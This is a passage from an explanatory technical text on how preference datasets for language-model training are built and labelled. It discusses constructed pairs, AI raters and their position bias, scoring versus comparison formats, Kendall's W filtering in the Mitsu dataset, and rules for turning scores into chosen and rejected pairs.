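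*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models developed in Switzerland, describes a large-scale version of this approach. At each training step, the current 8-billion-parameter policy wrote 12 responses to each prompt. An AI model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair for that step's DPO update. One pass through 242,688 prompts produced about 2.9 million responses and took less than 12 hours, so the AI rater scored at least 67 responses a second. No team of people could score responses that fast, so strictly on-policy preference data on this scale depends on an automatic rater.

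The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model generated only eight responses per prompt because generation required 144 computing nodes, compared with 24 for the smaller model. Training it only on its own responses led to short, brittle answers, so the developers first trained it on stored response pairs from other models.

### Pairs made by construction

Sometimes the way a pair is made settles which response is better, and no rater is needed. The simplest case is a problem with a known answer. The builder samples several solutions, checks each one, and pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one. If the model is right with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $n$ attempts include at least one of each is

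$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The chance that eight attempts include both a correct and an incorrect solution is 99% for a problem that the model solves half the time, 57% for one it solves 90% of the time and 8% for one it solves 99% of the time. Pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones therefore produces most pairs from problems of medium difficulty and few from those that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Checking only the final answer also misses bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

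A second kind of constructed pair teaches a model to obey constraints. Suppose the prompt is "Explain photosynthesis in under 50 words". The chosen response comes from the full prompt, and the rejected one comes from "Explain photosynthesis" alone, so it is likely to run too long. Both go into the dataset under the full prompt. The two responses may be equally accurate and well written, so that the main difference between them is whether they meet the word limit. If every constraint were an upper limit on length, the model could learn just to be brief, so the dataset needs many kinds of constraint, including some that call for longer answers.

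The labels in such pairs still need checking, since a response can break a constraint in its prompt or happen to meet one that the prompt left out. The Apertus developers checked supervised examples with constraints in two steps, which would also suit preference pairs. A program first tested whether each response met its constraint, and an AI model then checked for incoherent answers and for prompts that contradicted their constraints.

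Builders can also edit a response to make it worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes RM-Bench, a test for reward models in which the two responses may differ by only a few words that introduce a factual error. In its hardest pairs, the false response has the more attractive style. The error in such pairs is known exactly, but somebody chose to insert it, and it may not be one a model would make by itself.

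Experts can improve the other side of the pair by writing the chosen response. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* describes a set of 5,386 pairs for 2,243 prompts. An expert wrote the chosen response in 91% of the pairs, and most prompts have two or three rejected responses from different models. The expert responses can be better than anything the models would produce, but a reward model could get at least 91% of the labels right just by distinguishing an expert's prose from a model's. Training a policy directly on such pairs also reintroduces a good deal of imitation, because the policy learns to favour text that a person wrote as an example.

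### Bad responses from the stronger model

To get an easy contrast, dataset builders usually pair a strong model's response with a weak model's. The strong model's response is nearly always better, so the label is easy to obtain and mostly correct. But in these pairs, fluency and layout predict the label about as well as the content does.

For Nemotron-Cascade, a family of NVIDIA reasoning models from December 2025, Wang, Lee and colleagues reversed this arrangement. They paired *bad* responses from the stronger model with *good* responses from the weaker one, following an idea from earlier work on bias in reward models. To get a bad response from a good model, they changed the question:

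1. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, rewrote the original prompt so that it was slightly off topic.
2. The stronger model, a later version called DeepSeek-V3-0324, answered the rewritten prompt.
3. The weaker model, the original DeepSeek-V3, answered the original prompt.
4. Both answers went into the dataset under the original prompt, with the weaker model's answer as the chosen one.

For example, a question about pruning a lemon tree might be rewritten to ask about an olive tree, and the rejected response would be a polished guide to pruning olives. A reward model that scores polish will get this pair wrong unless it also checks the response against the original question. Wang, Lee and colleagues explain that without deliberately bad responses from the stronger model, the responses in each pair would be too easy for the reward model to tell apart.

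In one study that trained reward models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, the smaller models' scores depended more on a response's style than on its overall quality.

The generated pairs were combined with two human-rated datasets, HelpSteer2 with about 10,000 pairs and HelpSteer3 with about 36,000 after ties were removed. NVIDIA's own additions made up roughly 36,000 of the 82,000 total. The mixture makes sense because the off-topic method produces only one kind of mistake. It can train a model to judge relevance, but not to detect, for instance, a false date in an otherwise relevant answer. The researchers also tried telling strong models to write answers with subtle errors, which would have covered that case, but it didn't work.

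### What the large datasets of 2025 and 2026 do

Recent dataset builders mostly reuse earlier prompts, and some also reuse the responses. The largest example is SynPref-40M, which was used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% contain prompts or responses written by language models. The researchers first tried keeping only the prompts and sampling new responses, but couldn't afford to do this at scale. They also wanted to show that the existing pairs contained useful information that others had failed to extract.

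Existing pairs are easy to collect, but the collector has no control over which models wrote the responses or how the original builders paired them. Liu and colleagues put most of their effort into checking and correcting the labels, and kept 26 million pairs. Their dataset covers tasks unevenly, with 73% information requests and coding and only 4% creative writing, which no program can check. More than 95% of the pairs are in English.

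The human-rated HelpSteer3 is far smaller, but it covers science, code and languages other than English as well as general questions. The preference dataset for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 260,000 prompts from 23 sources, including UltraFeedback, and fills several of UltraFeedback's gaps. In the filtered version that the Apertus developers used, about 17% of the prompts concern code, 11% math and 11% safety, and about 4% come from sets of longer conversations.

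The Apertus developers kept these prompts but discarded the responses and labels. For the stored dataset, they had 24 models answer every prompt, whereas UltraFeedback had picked four models at random for each one. The 24 models ranged from 0.5 to 675 billion parameters and wrote 6.2 million responses. For each prompt, the developers kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which left 245,898 pairs after filtering.

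The pool is large and varied, but the pairs built from it are less varied. *Apertus 1.5* lists how often each model supplied the chosen and the rejected response. The shares below are summed by model family.

| Model family | Models in the pool | Share of chosen responses | Share of rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 12 | 76% | 14% |
| Mistral | 6 | 20% | 23% |
| EuroLLM | 3 | 3% | 40% |
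| Others | 3 | 2% | 24% |

In at least 62% of the pairs, then, a Qwen response beats one from another family, while the reverse happens in at most 14%. UltraFeedback mixed model sizes to try to break this sort of link between style and quality. The Apertus pool has Qwen models of many sizes, from 0.5 to 397 billion parameters, but the small ones rarely write the worst of the 24 responses. One EuroLLM model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 38% of the rejected responses, and two other small models wrote another 36%. Mixing sizes helps only if the pairs also include responses from weaker models in the same families as the best ones.

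Sampling settings may have widened the gap. All 24 models ran at the same temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. But each model kept its own default rule for excluding improbable tokens, and the Qwen3 models had stricter defaults than some others. A model without such a rule is more likely to pick an improbable token, which can make the rest of its response worse. That might help explain why Phi-4-mini, with 4 billion parameters, scored below a Qwen model an eighth of its size.

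The rater, Qwen3-235B, may also have contributed. It is one of the 24 models and wrote 22% of the chosen responses, more than any other model. The developers say they can't rule out that it favoured its own answers.

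## Rating and ranking the responses

A dataset builder can have raters score the responses, compare them in pairs or rank a whole list. The preferred response in a pair often changes with the format, even though scores imply comparisons and comparisons can produce a ranking. It sometimes changes when only the order of the two responses on the page changes.

### Three labelling formats

Scoring responses one at a time takes the fewest judgements. Five responses need five scores, but comparing every pair takes ten comparisons. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of label from GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of $150 for about 24,600 scores and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. A score also shows how good a response is, so a dataset builder can tell a pair of good responses from a pair of bad ones. However, raters interpret the same scale differently and tend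 to use only part of it. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave most responses 5 or 6 out of 7, which left many ties.

Raters don't need a common scale to compare two responses, but simply picking the better one doesn't record how much better it is. They can record that with a graded scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an NVIDIA team had human raters choose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction, or reject both responses as invalid. Raters couldn't choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

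A rater who compares responses in pairs may prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found such inconsistencies in 10.8% of cases when Llama 3 8B compared UltraFeedback responses, and in 7.6% when the 70-billion-parameter version did.

Ranking a whole list avoids these conflicts and produces many pairs from one judgement. But the order of two responses can depend on what else is in the list. Tripathi and colleagues asked the same models to rank A, B and C, then replaced C with D. When the replaced response was last in the list, A and B swapped order in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger one. When it was first, they swapped in 17.0% and 13.5% of cases.

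### How GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback combines two of these formats. GPT-4 saw all four responses to a prompt at once but gave each its own scores. Cui and colleagues worried that the ratings would be subjective and partly random, so they added four safeguards.

UltraFeedback splits quality into four aspects: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A rater who gives a single overall score has to decide how much a false date counts against otherwise useful advice, and may decide differently each time.

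They also wrote out what each score from 1 to 5 means, so that a 4 for one prompt would be comparable to a 4 for another. For instruction following, the standard runs as follows:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The response is irrelevant |
| 2 | It addresses one part of the instruction, and does so poorly |
| 3 | It meets either the goal or the restrictions but neglects the other, or departs slightly from both |
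| 4 | It comes close, with minor departures |
| 5 | It meets every requirement |

GPT-4 scored the four responses together to hold them to the same standard, since it might score more strictly in one run than in the next. It also had to justify each score by the written standard. About 256,000 responses received four scores each, for a total of just over a million. In a separate run for each response, GPT-4 wrote advice on how to improve it and gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

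The ratings for the vitamin D question from the previous section show that the aspects still overlap. For following the instruction, Falcon 40B got 3, GPT-4 got 4, and Llama 2 70B Chat and UltraLM 13B got 5. The user had asked only for the general consensus on the best time to take the supplement. GPT-4's answer gave a consensus but lost a point because, according to the rationale, it could have included more detail on the factors involved. This criticism is about helpfulness, and it favours longer answers even in a rating that should measure compliance.

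Cui and colleagues tested the protocol by training one reward model on the average of the four aspect scores and another on the overall score. Both models also trained on about 410,000 human-labelled pairs. Across four sets of human preferences, the aspect-score model averaged 71.0% accuracy and the overall-score model 69.9%. About three quarters of the difference came from one set, WebGPT, where the models scored 65.2% and 62.0%. GPT-4 also gave the overall scores to one response at a time and on a different scale, so the comparison can't show which safeguard helped. The later AIR study does compare rating prompts directly.

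The researchers also asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from test sets. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random answers. The students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 thus agreed with the students about as often as they agreed with one another, but people often disagree about such pairs.

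### Position bias

A rater has position bias if a response's position affects the label the rater gives it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes an early test in which AI models judged the same two responses in both orders. Most of the models favoured whichever response came first.

Cui and colleagues found that SteamSHP, an open reward model that reads two responses together, strongly favoured whichever came first. On helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, it agreed with the human preference 72.0% of the time when the preferred response came first, but only 38.8% of the time when it came second. It chose the first response in about two thirds of all cases, and its average accuracy was 55.4%.

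The bias varies in direction and size. When models compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. The model chose the later summary in both orders for 794 of these pairs and the earlier one in both orders for a single pair. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which showed each pair in both orders, the first response's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier and reasoning models generally had less bias than small, cheap ones.

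An average like this can miss position bias. A model that favours the first response on half the prompts and the second on the other half appears unbiased on average, even though the order decided every verdict. Counting the verdicts that change when the order is swapped avoids this problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. The count somewhat overstates position bias because it includes verdicts that would have changed at random.

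Published figures also depend on how researchers extract the verdict. A low-compute method uses only the verdict token the model is most likely to write first. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs for which the model didn't naturally begin with a verdict. With this method, 89.7% of the verdicts changed with the order of the responses, compared with 47.5% when the model wrote out its answer.

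Human raters may have a milder position bias. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest either that raters favour what they read last or that stronger models wrote more of the second responses. The scores for individual responses also favour the second, but they don't show which explanation is right, because raters could see both responses when scoring them.

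Telling an AI rater to ignore the order isn't a reliable solution. The comparison prompt that Tripathi and colleagues wrote includes such an instruction, yet they left GPT models out of their study partly because of strong position bias. Two other remedies work by changing the order itself:

- **Shuffling.** The builder puts the responses in a random order for each prompt. Individual labels can still be wrong, but the errors don't consistently favour one model. If GPT-4's response always came first, a reward model could learn the rater's position bias as a preference for GPT-4's style.
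- **Reversing.** The rater judges each pair in both orders, which doubles the cost but identifies doubtful pairs. Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie whenever the winner changed. Others average the two results.

Reversing a list of seven responses covers only two of its 5,040 possible orders, so builders shuffle long lists instead. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) shuffled its responses, though it reports that position had only a small average effect when AI raters ranked five at once. Depending on its position, a response came top between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with 20% for an unbiased rater.

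### How far scores and comparisons agree

Bansal and colleagues collected scores and comparisons independently for the same responses. They converted each pair of scores into a verdict, with the higher score winning and equal scores counting as a tie. The table compares these verdicts with the direct comparisons for 42,000 pairs labelled by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 500 labelled by people.

| Result | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Human raters |
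|---|---|---|
| Both formats give the same result | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| One format gives a tie, the other a winner | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| The formats give opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements therefore involve a tie, and reversals are much rarer. But the agreement is weaker than it looks, because unrelated scores and comparisons with the same overall numbers of ties and wins would still agree by chance on 38% of pairs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 33% for people. When both formats gave a winner, it was the same response only 62% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66% for people.

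The formats disagreed partly because the pairs were hard to judge. All the responses came from one small model, Alpaca 7B, and the formats disagreed most where the responses were close in quality. Raters also paid attention to different things depending on the format. In one example, those who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the responses separately marked the dense one down for departing from the instructions. Ordinary disagreement between people also contributed. One person's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie.

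HelpSteer2-Preference found much closer agreement between ratings and comparisons. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference between them, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. However, the same people saw both responses together, scored each one and then compared them in one sitting, so they could easily keep their answers consistent. The researchers also averaged the three most similar of each task's three to five comparisons, which removed some of the noise. The high correlation shows that the formats can agree under these conditions, but not that a score given to a response in isolation predicts a later comparison.

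Even here, comparisons added information. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### Which format trains better models

To find out whether the format matters for training, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They dropped the tasks on which raters disagreed widely, then the 22% of remaining tasks whose average preference rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

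| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, with stronger preferences counting for more | 92.7% |
| Scores first, then comparisons with strength | 93.7% |

The gap of 0.3 points between scores and graded comparisons is too small to show that either format is better. Ignoring the strength of the preferences made a larger difference, lowering the result by 1.2 points. Using both kinds of label gave the best result, which fits the finding that comparisons can separate responses with equal scores. A further adjustment to the model's weights raised that result to 94.1%. Wang and colleagues add that in early experiments, pairs derived from scores were less useful for this kind of training than pairs that raters had compared directly.

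Bansal and colleagues found that the better format can depend on how one tests the result. They used reward models to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca, then had people compare the picks with the responses of an older OpenAI model. Alpaca's win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with one trained on scores and 45.1% with one trained on comparisons. But when people scored the responses individually, the two reward models were nearly tied, with a gain of 5.0 points for the one trained on scores and 4.3 for the one trained on comparisons.

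Comparing responses draws attention to small differences between them, including irrelevant ones. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs that four open models had judged and had another AI model rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, while keeping the same facts and mistakes. The rewrite changed the preference in about 35% of cases when the four models compared the responses and 9% when they scored each one separately.

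In a second test, both responses met all of the prompt's formatting instructions, and the raters were supposed to judge only that, so the correct result was a tie. Raters gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of the pairs when they scored each response separately, but called a tie for only 2% to 7% when they compared the responses directly, although they had that option. Separate scoring is therefore safer for a requirement that a response either meets or doesn't. Its advantage is less clear on open-ended tasks, because a coarse scale hides small real differences as well as irrelevant ones.

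### Ranking the same responses five times

Even when the format stays the same, a rater may not judge the same pair the same way twice. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. On average, it took 11 votes to reproduce the majority verdict of all 50 with 95% probability. The study is small and deliberately uses pairs of similar quality. However, such pairs also occur in preference datasets, and many builders collect only one judgement per pair.

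*Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) proposed Repeated Ranking to deal with inconsistent rankings. The rater ranks the same responses several times, and the dataset builder keeps only the prompts for which the rankings agree. Devine used this method to make Mitsu, a preference dataset in 62 languages.

The prompts came from Tagengo, a collection of questions people had asked chat models. Devine took at most 100 per language, which gave 2,996 prompts, and had seven models answer each one: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Starling 7B Beta, two Command R models and two Qwen 1.5 models. After removing prompts with unfinished responses or failed rankings, Devine had 2,714 left.

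GPT-4 then ranked all seven responses to each prompt five times. It received them labelled A to G in a random order, briefly explained the merits and faults of each in a different random order, and then ranked them, with ties allowed. The criteria were relevance, accuracy, creativity where appropriate, detail and fluency in the language the user would expect. The fluency criterion was meant to stop GPT-4 from rewarding, for example, a correct answer in English to a question in Thai.

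Only 8.4% of the top responses came top all five times, and 20.2% of the bottom responses came bottom all five times. But this is a strict test, since even a response with a 61% chance of coming top in each ranking would do so all five times only about 8.4% of the time. Both figures are far above chance. If seven responses were ranked at random, a response that came top once would come top the next four times only 0.04% of the time.

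Devine kept GPT-4 at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and changed only the order of the responses and of the explanations between the five runs. The changes in ranking therefore probably reflect sensitivity to order more than random sampling. An effect that looks small on average can still change many individual rankings.

### Measuring agreement with Kendall's W

To measure how well the five rankings of a prompt agreed, Devine used Kendall's $W$, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose there are $m$ rankings of $n$ responses. For each response $i$, add up its ranks to get $R_i$. If the rankings agree, some responses have very low sums and others very high ones. If they don't, the sums are all close to their average, $\bar R$. The statistic measures this spread:

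$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2\,(n^3 - n)}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - \bar R)^2$$

This version is for rankings without ties. Devine illustrates it with three rankings of four answers to the question "What is the capital of France?"

| Answer | First ranking | Second ranking | Third ranking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris - the city of love | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
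| Paris is the capital of France. | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The average sum is 7.5, so $S = 1.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 1.5^2 = 5$. With $m = 3$ and $n = 4$,

$$W = \frac{12 \times 5}{9 \times 60} \approx 0.11$$

Random rankings have an average $W$ of $1/m$, which is one third here, so these three rankings agree less than random ones do on average. That makes sense, because all four answers are correct and there is little reason to prefer one over another. Devine would leave this prompt out.

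In another example, the question is what the world's population was in 2023. "8 billion" comes first in all three rankings and "1 thousand" comes last, while "5 billion" is second and "8 thousand" third in all but one, where they swap. The ranks sum to 3, 12, 7 and 8, which gives $S = 41$ and $W \approx 0.91$. (Devine gives 0.644, but the printed rankings don't produce that value.) This prompt would stay in the dataset, with "8 billion" as the chosen response and "1 thousand" as the rejected one.

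A high $W$ may mean that the label is reliable, that the responses differ a lot in quality, or both. Devine expected both to help, reasoning that a model can't learn much from two nearly identical responses. But $W$ also depends on how the middle responses are ranked, and training uses only the top and bottom ones. Devine notes that measuring agreement on just those two might work better.

### Does training on consistent rankings help?

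Devine combined each prompt's five rankings with a Borda count, which gives a response points according to its place in each ranking, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Devine then trained Suzume 8B, a multilingual model built on Llama 3 that had already gone through SFT, using ORPO, which combines imitation of the chosen response with a penalty for making the rejected one likely. Devine trained one copy of the model on all the pairs and three others on the 75%, 50% and 25% of pairs with the highest $W$.

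GPT-4 Turbo then scored the models' MT-Bench answers out of 10 in six languages, with 80 questions in each except Russian, which had fewer. The models were also tested on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test in which a model had to give the right answer a higher probability than any of the three wrong ones. The table shows averages over the six MT-Bench languages and 12 Belebele languages.

| Training data | Prompts | MT-Bench | Belebele |
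|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 7.42 | 66.4% |
| All pairs | 2,714 | 7.71 | 53.5% |
| Most consistent three quarters | 2,018 | 7.78 | 66.2% |
| Most consistent half | 1,350 | 7.91 | 60.2% |
| Most consistent quarter | 674 | 7.84 | 66.9% |
| Random half | About 1,350 | 7.47 | Not reported |

The best evidence for the method is the comparison between the two halves, which contain the same amount of data. The consistent half scored 0.44 higher on MT-Bench and was ahead in all six languages, but the six results aren't independent because they come from the same two trained models. The filter also changed the mix of languages, keeping 73% of the Greek prompts in the consistent half but only 29% of the Spanish ones. A random half would keep roughly the original mix. Consistency may still help, but with only one training run per dataset, it's impossible to tell how much of the difference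 was due to chance.

The evidence that the consistent half is better than *all* the data is weaker. The advantage is only 0.20 points, and most of it comes from German and Russian. The two models tied in English, and the one trained on all the data was slightly ahead in French. If scores vary by about 2 points from question to question, the average over 80 questions would have a standard error of about 0.2, and the average over six languages about 0.1, before counting variation between training runs. The differences between the three filtered datasets' scores (7.78, 7.91 and 7.84) are also too small to show that half is the best proportion to keep. GPT-4 was also the rater, so a judge from the same family may favour similar responses.

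Belebele has no AI judge, and its results are harder to explain. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points from the consistent quarter to the half, rose by 6.0 at three quarters, and fell by 12.7 with the full dataset. Each filtered dataset contains all the smaller ones, so accuracy should have fallen steadily if inconsistent pairs were harmful. The model trained on half scored lower than the one trained on three quarters in all 12 languages, so the particular test questions are unlikely to explain the difference. It may have come from chance variation in training rather than the data. Repeating each run with different random settings would help to tell which.

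The two tests can give opposite results for the same language. In Russian, the model trained on the consistent half had the highest MT-Bench score, 8.94, but its Belebele accuracy fell from 71.6% before training to 57.3%. Someone who looked only at the chat scores would choose this model and miss the drop in accuracy.

The experiment also tests only the filter, not the value of repeating the rankings, because every version, including the one trained on all the data, used labels based on all five rankings. To test repetition, Mitsu could be compared with a dataset that GPT-4 had ranked only once, or with a larger dataset built from the same number of rankings. The 13,570 rankings used for Mitsu could have covered five times as many prompts once each. Devine chose five repetitions because of the budget.

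## Turning ratings into ranked lists and preference pairs

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt on four aspects, giving 16 scores per prompt. DPO and most reward models need pairs instead, so a dataset builder combines each response's scores into one number, ranks the responses and decides which pairs to keep. Different choices at these steps can produce quite different pairs from the same ratings.

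### From several scores to one order

Suppose a prompt asks for a short history of the Eiffel Tower, and a rater scores four responses from 1 to 5. Response B is complete and well organized but gets a date badly wrong. Response C is accurate and clear about which claims are uncertain, but leaves out much of what the user wanted.

| Response | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Average with truthfulness counted twice |
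|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 | 4.8 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.0 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 | 4.4 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

With equal weights, B and C tie, although B is less truthful and C is less helpful. Counting truthfulness twice puts C ahead, while counting helpfulness twice puts B ahead, 4.4 to 4.0. The ratings alone don't determine which of the two is better, so the builder has to decide by choosing the weights, as Cui and colleagues did when they weighted the ratings equally.

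When scores are averaged, a high score on one aspect can make up for a low score on another. A gate prevents this by ranking every response that fails a requirement below every response that meets it. If the requirement is a truthfulness score of at least 4, C ranks above B, and would do so even if B had full marks for everything else.

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compares a gate with a plain sum of the scores by training the same base model with DPO on 4,000 pairs from each method. With pairs from the gate, 31.1% of the trained model's responses met the study's target, against 13.4% with pairs from the sum. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the results were nearly equal, at 64.7% and 64.2%, because the format scores hardly varied and both sets of pairs provided much the same training signal. The way of combining scores therefore matters most when the scores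 conflict.

*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 paper, argues that a widely used version of UltraFeedback with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt encodes a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. When 500 random pairs were rescored, two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of them, but a scorer trained to judge safety agreed on only 45.2%. This is good evidence that the labels don't measure safety, but weaker evidence of a trade-off, since 45.2% is only slightly below the 50% expected by chance. UltraFeedback's builders also didn't deliberately include prompts about safety, so in many pairs the two responses may be equally safe.

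### Which pairs to keep

With equal weights, the order in the example is A, then B and C tied, then D. The table shows the pairs that five common rules produce, with the chosen response first in each pair.

| Rule | Pairs | Margins |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | A–B, A–C, A–D, B–D, C–D | 0.5, 0.5, 2.25, 1.75, 1.75 |
| Best against every lower response | A–B, A–C, A–D | 0.5, 0.5, 2.25 |
| Best against a random lower response | One of A–B, A–C and A–D | 1.08 on average |
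| Best against worst | A–D | 2.25 |
| All pairs with a margin of at least 1 | A–D, B–D, C–D | 2.25, 1.75, 1.75 |

One rule is to use every possible pair. Four responses form six pairs, but the tie between B and C leaves five. Counting truthfulness twice breaks the tie and adds C–B as the sixth. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes small models that extract text from documents, formed all ten pairs from five responses to each item, 237,260 pairs in total, and then filtered them by score and margin.

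**Pairing the best response with the worst** gives the widest margin and usually the safest label. Response A scores higher than response D on every aspect, so no choice of positive weights can reverse their order. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of pairs, calls this the conventional method. *BEACON* (2025) applies it to 16 responses per prompt and leaves out any prompt whose responses all have the same score. One drawback is that the weakest models write most of the rejected responses. In Mitsu, Devine's multilingual dataset, two of the seven models, Starling 7B Beta and GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the great majority of them.

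**Best against a random lower response.** Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used this rule in *Zephyr* to turn UltraFeedback into training data for a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They chose it over best against worst to make the pairs more varied and the task harder for DPO. In the example, the rule picks A–B one time in three. A and B differ in score only on truthfulness, so the pair shows that difference much more clearly than A–D does.

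The data-labelling company Argilla first released a version of UltraFeedback that paired the best response to each prompt with one random lower-rated response. It later released a version that pairs the best response with every lower-rated one, according to Hugging Face's collection *preference datasets for dpo*. This triples the number of pairs, but each prompt still has only one chosen response.

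Many builders set a minimum rating margin for pairs, because small margins are more likely to come from noise in the ratings. But in the example, a minimum of 1 leaves only pairs that reject D. The model would learn to avoid a poor response but would not be trained on any comparison between two fairly good ones.

These rules also produce datasets of very different sizes. UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts with four responses each, which yield at most 383,802 pairs if the builder keeps every pair, 191,901 if the best response is paired with each of the others, and 63,967 with one pair per prompt. For Nectar, with seven responses per prompt, the figures are about 3.8 million, 1.1 million and 183,000. A larger dataset isn't necessarily better, and the effect of each rule on the trained model is hard to predict. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that when the chosen response is the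 best available, the quality of the rejected one has no consistent effect.

### Ties and UltraFeedback's missing pairs

Cui and colleagues report 340,025 pairs for UltraFeedback, 43,777 fewer than the maximum, and don't explain the difference. Ties probably account for it. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which describes how to train chat models with open preference data, lists the same figure and explains that its counts include every possible comparison except those with equal scores. If ties account for the whole difference, about one comparison in nine was a tie.

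That rate is plausible because the average of four whole-number scores from 1 to 5 can take only 17 values. However, Cui and colleagues give only one count of ties, even though they trained one reward model on averaged aspect scores and another on overall scores, which should produce different numbers of ties.

Leaving out ties is common. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues encouraged contractors to mark a tie when two responses seemed about equally good, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. This avoids arbitrary labels but discards the information that two quite different responses are equally acceptable.

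Some ties end up as ordinary preference pairs by accident. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) give an example in *TODO* from the Zephyr team's release of UltraFeedback. The prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both responses correctly describe her work in ballet, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5. The chosen response ends with "Confidence: 95%", probably because of one of UltraFeedback's system prompts, so training on this pair rewards that ending despite the tied scores.

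The Zephyr paper describes its rule in two ways, which may explain how this happened. In one passage, the rejected response is chosen at random from the *lower-scoring* responses, while in another it is chosen at random from the remaining three. The two descriptions differ only when another response ties with the best.

Guo and colleagues propose keeping ties as a third kind of label. In the usual model of preferences, the chance that one response beats another depends on the difference between their scores, and the two chances add up to 1. Guo and colleagues leave room for a tie by adding a factor $\phi$ greater than 1:

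$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + \phi\, e^{r_2}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two responses. The chance that $y_2$ wins has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. In their experiments, $\phi$ is about 1.65, so two responses with equal scores each have a 38% chance of winning and a 24% chance of tying. Training on a tied pair pulls the two scores together.

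They tested this on Mistral 7B with 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. When ties made up 20% of the pairs, DPO's MT-Bench score was 5.55, down from 5.94 without ties. Their method scored 5.96 with ties and 5.85 without. But ties didn't consistently hurt DPO. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, DPO averaged 66.2% without ties, 70.8% with 20% ties and 65.6% with 30%. This rise and fall of about five points suggests that something other than ties, perhaps chance variation in training, had a large effect on these results.

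### Why many pairs are not many judgements

If GPT-4 misjudged one of the seven responses to a Nectar prompt, up to six pairs could be wrong. One wrong rating can also make several pairs wrong. Suppose the rater in the Eiffel Tower example should have given B a 5 for truthfulness. B's average would then be 4.75, so B should tie with A and beat C, and the one mistake made both results wrong.

Repetition causes a separate problem in training. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight comparisons, so a single pass through the data can train the reward model on the same response eight times. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the model overfitted after one pass, meaning it fitted the training data too closely and did worse on new comparisons.

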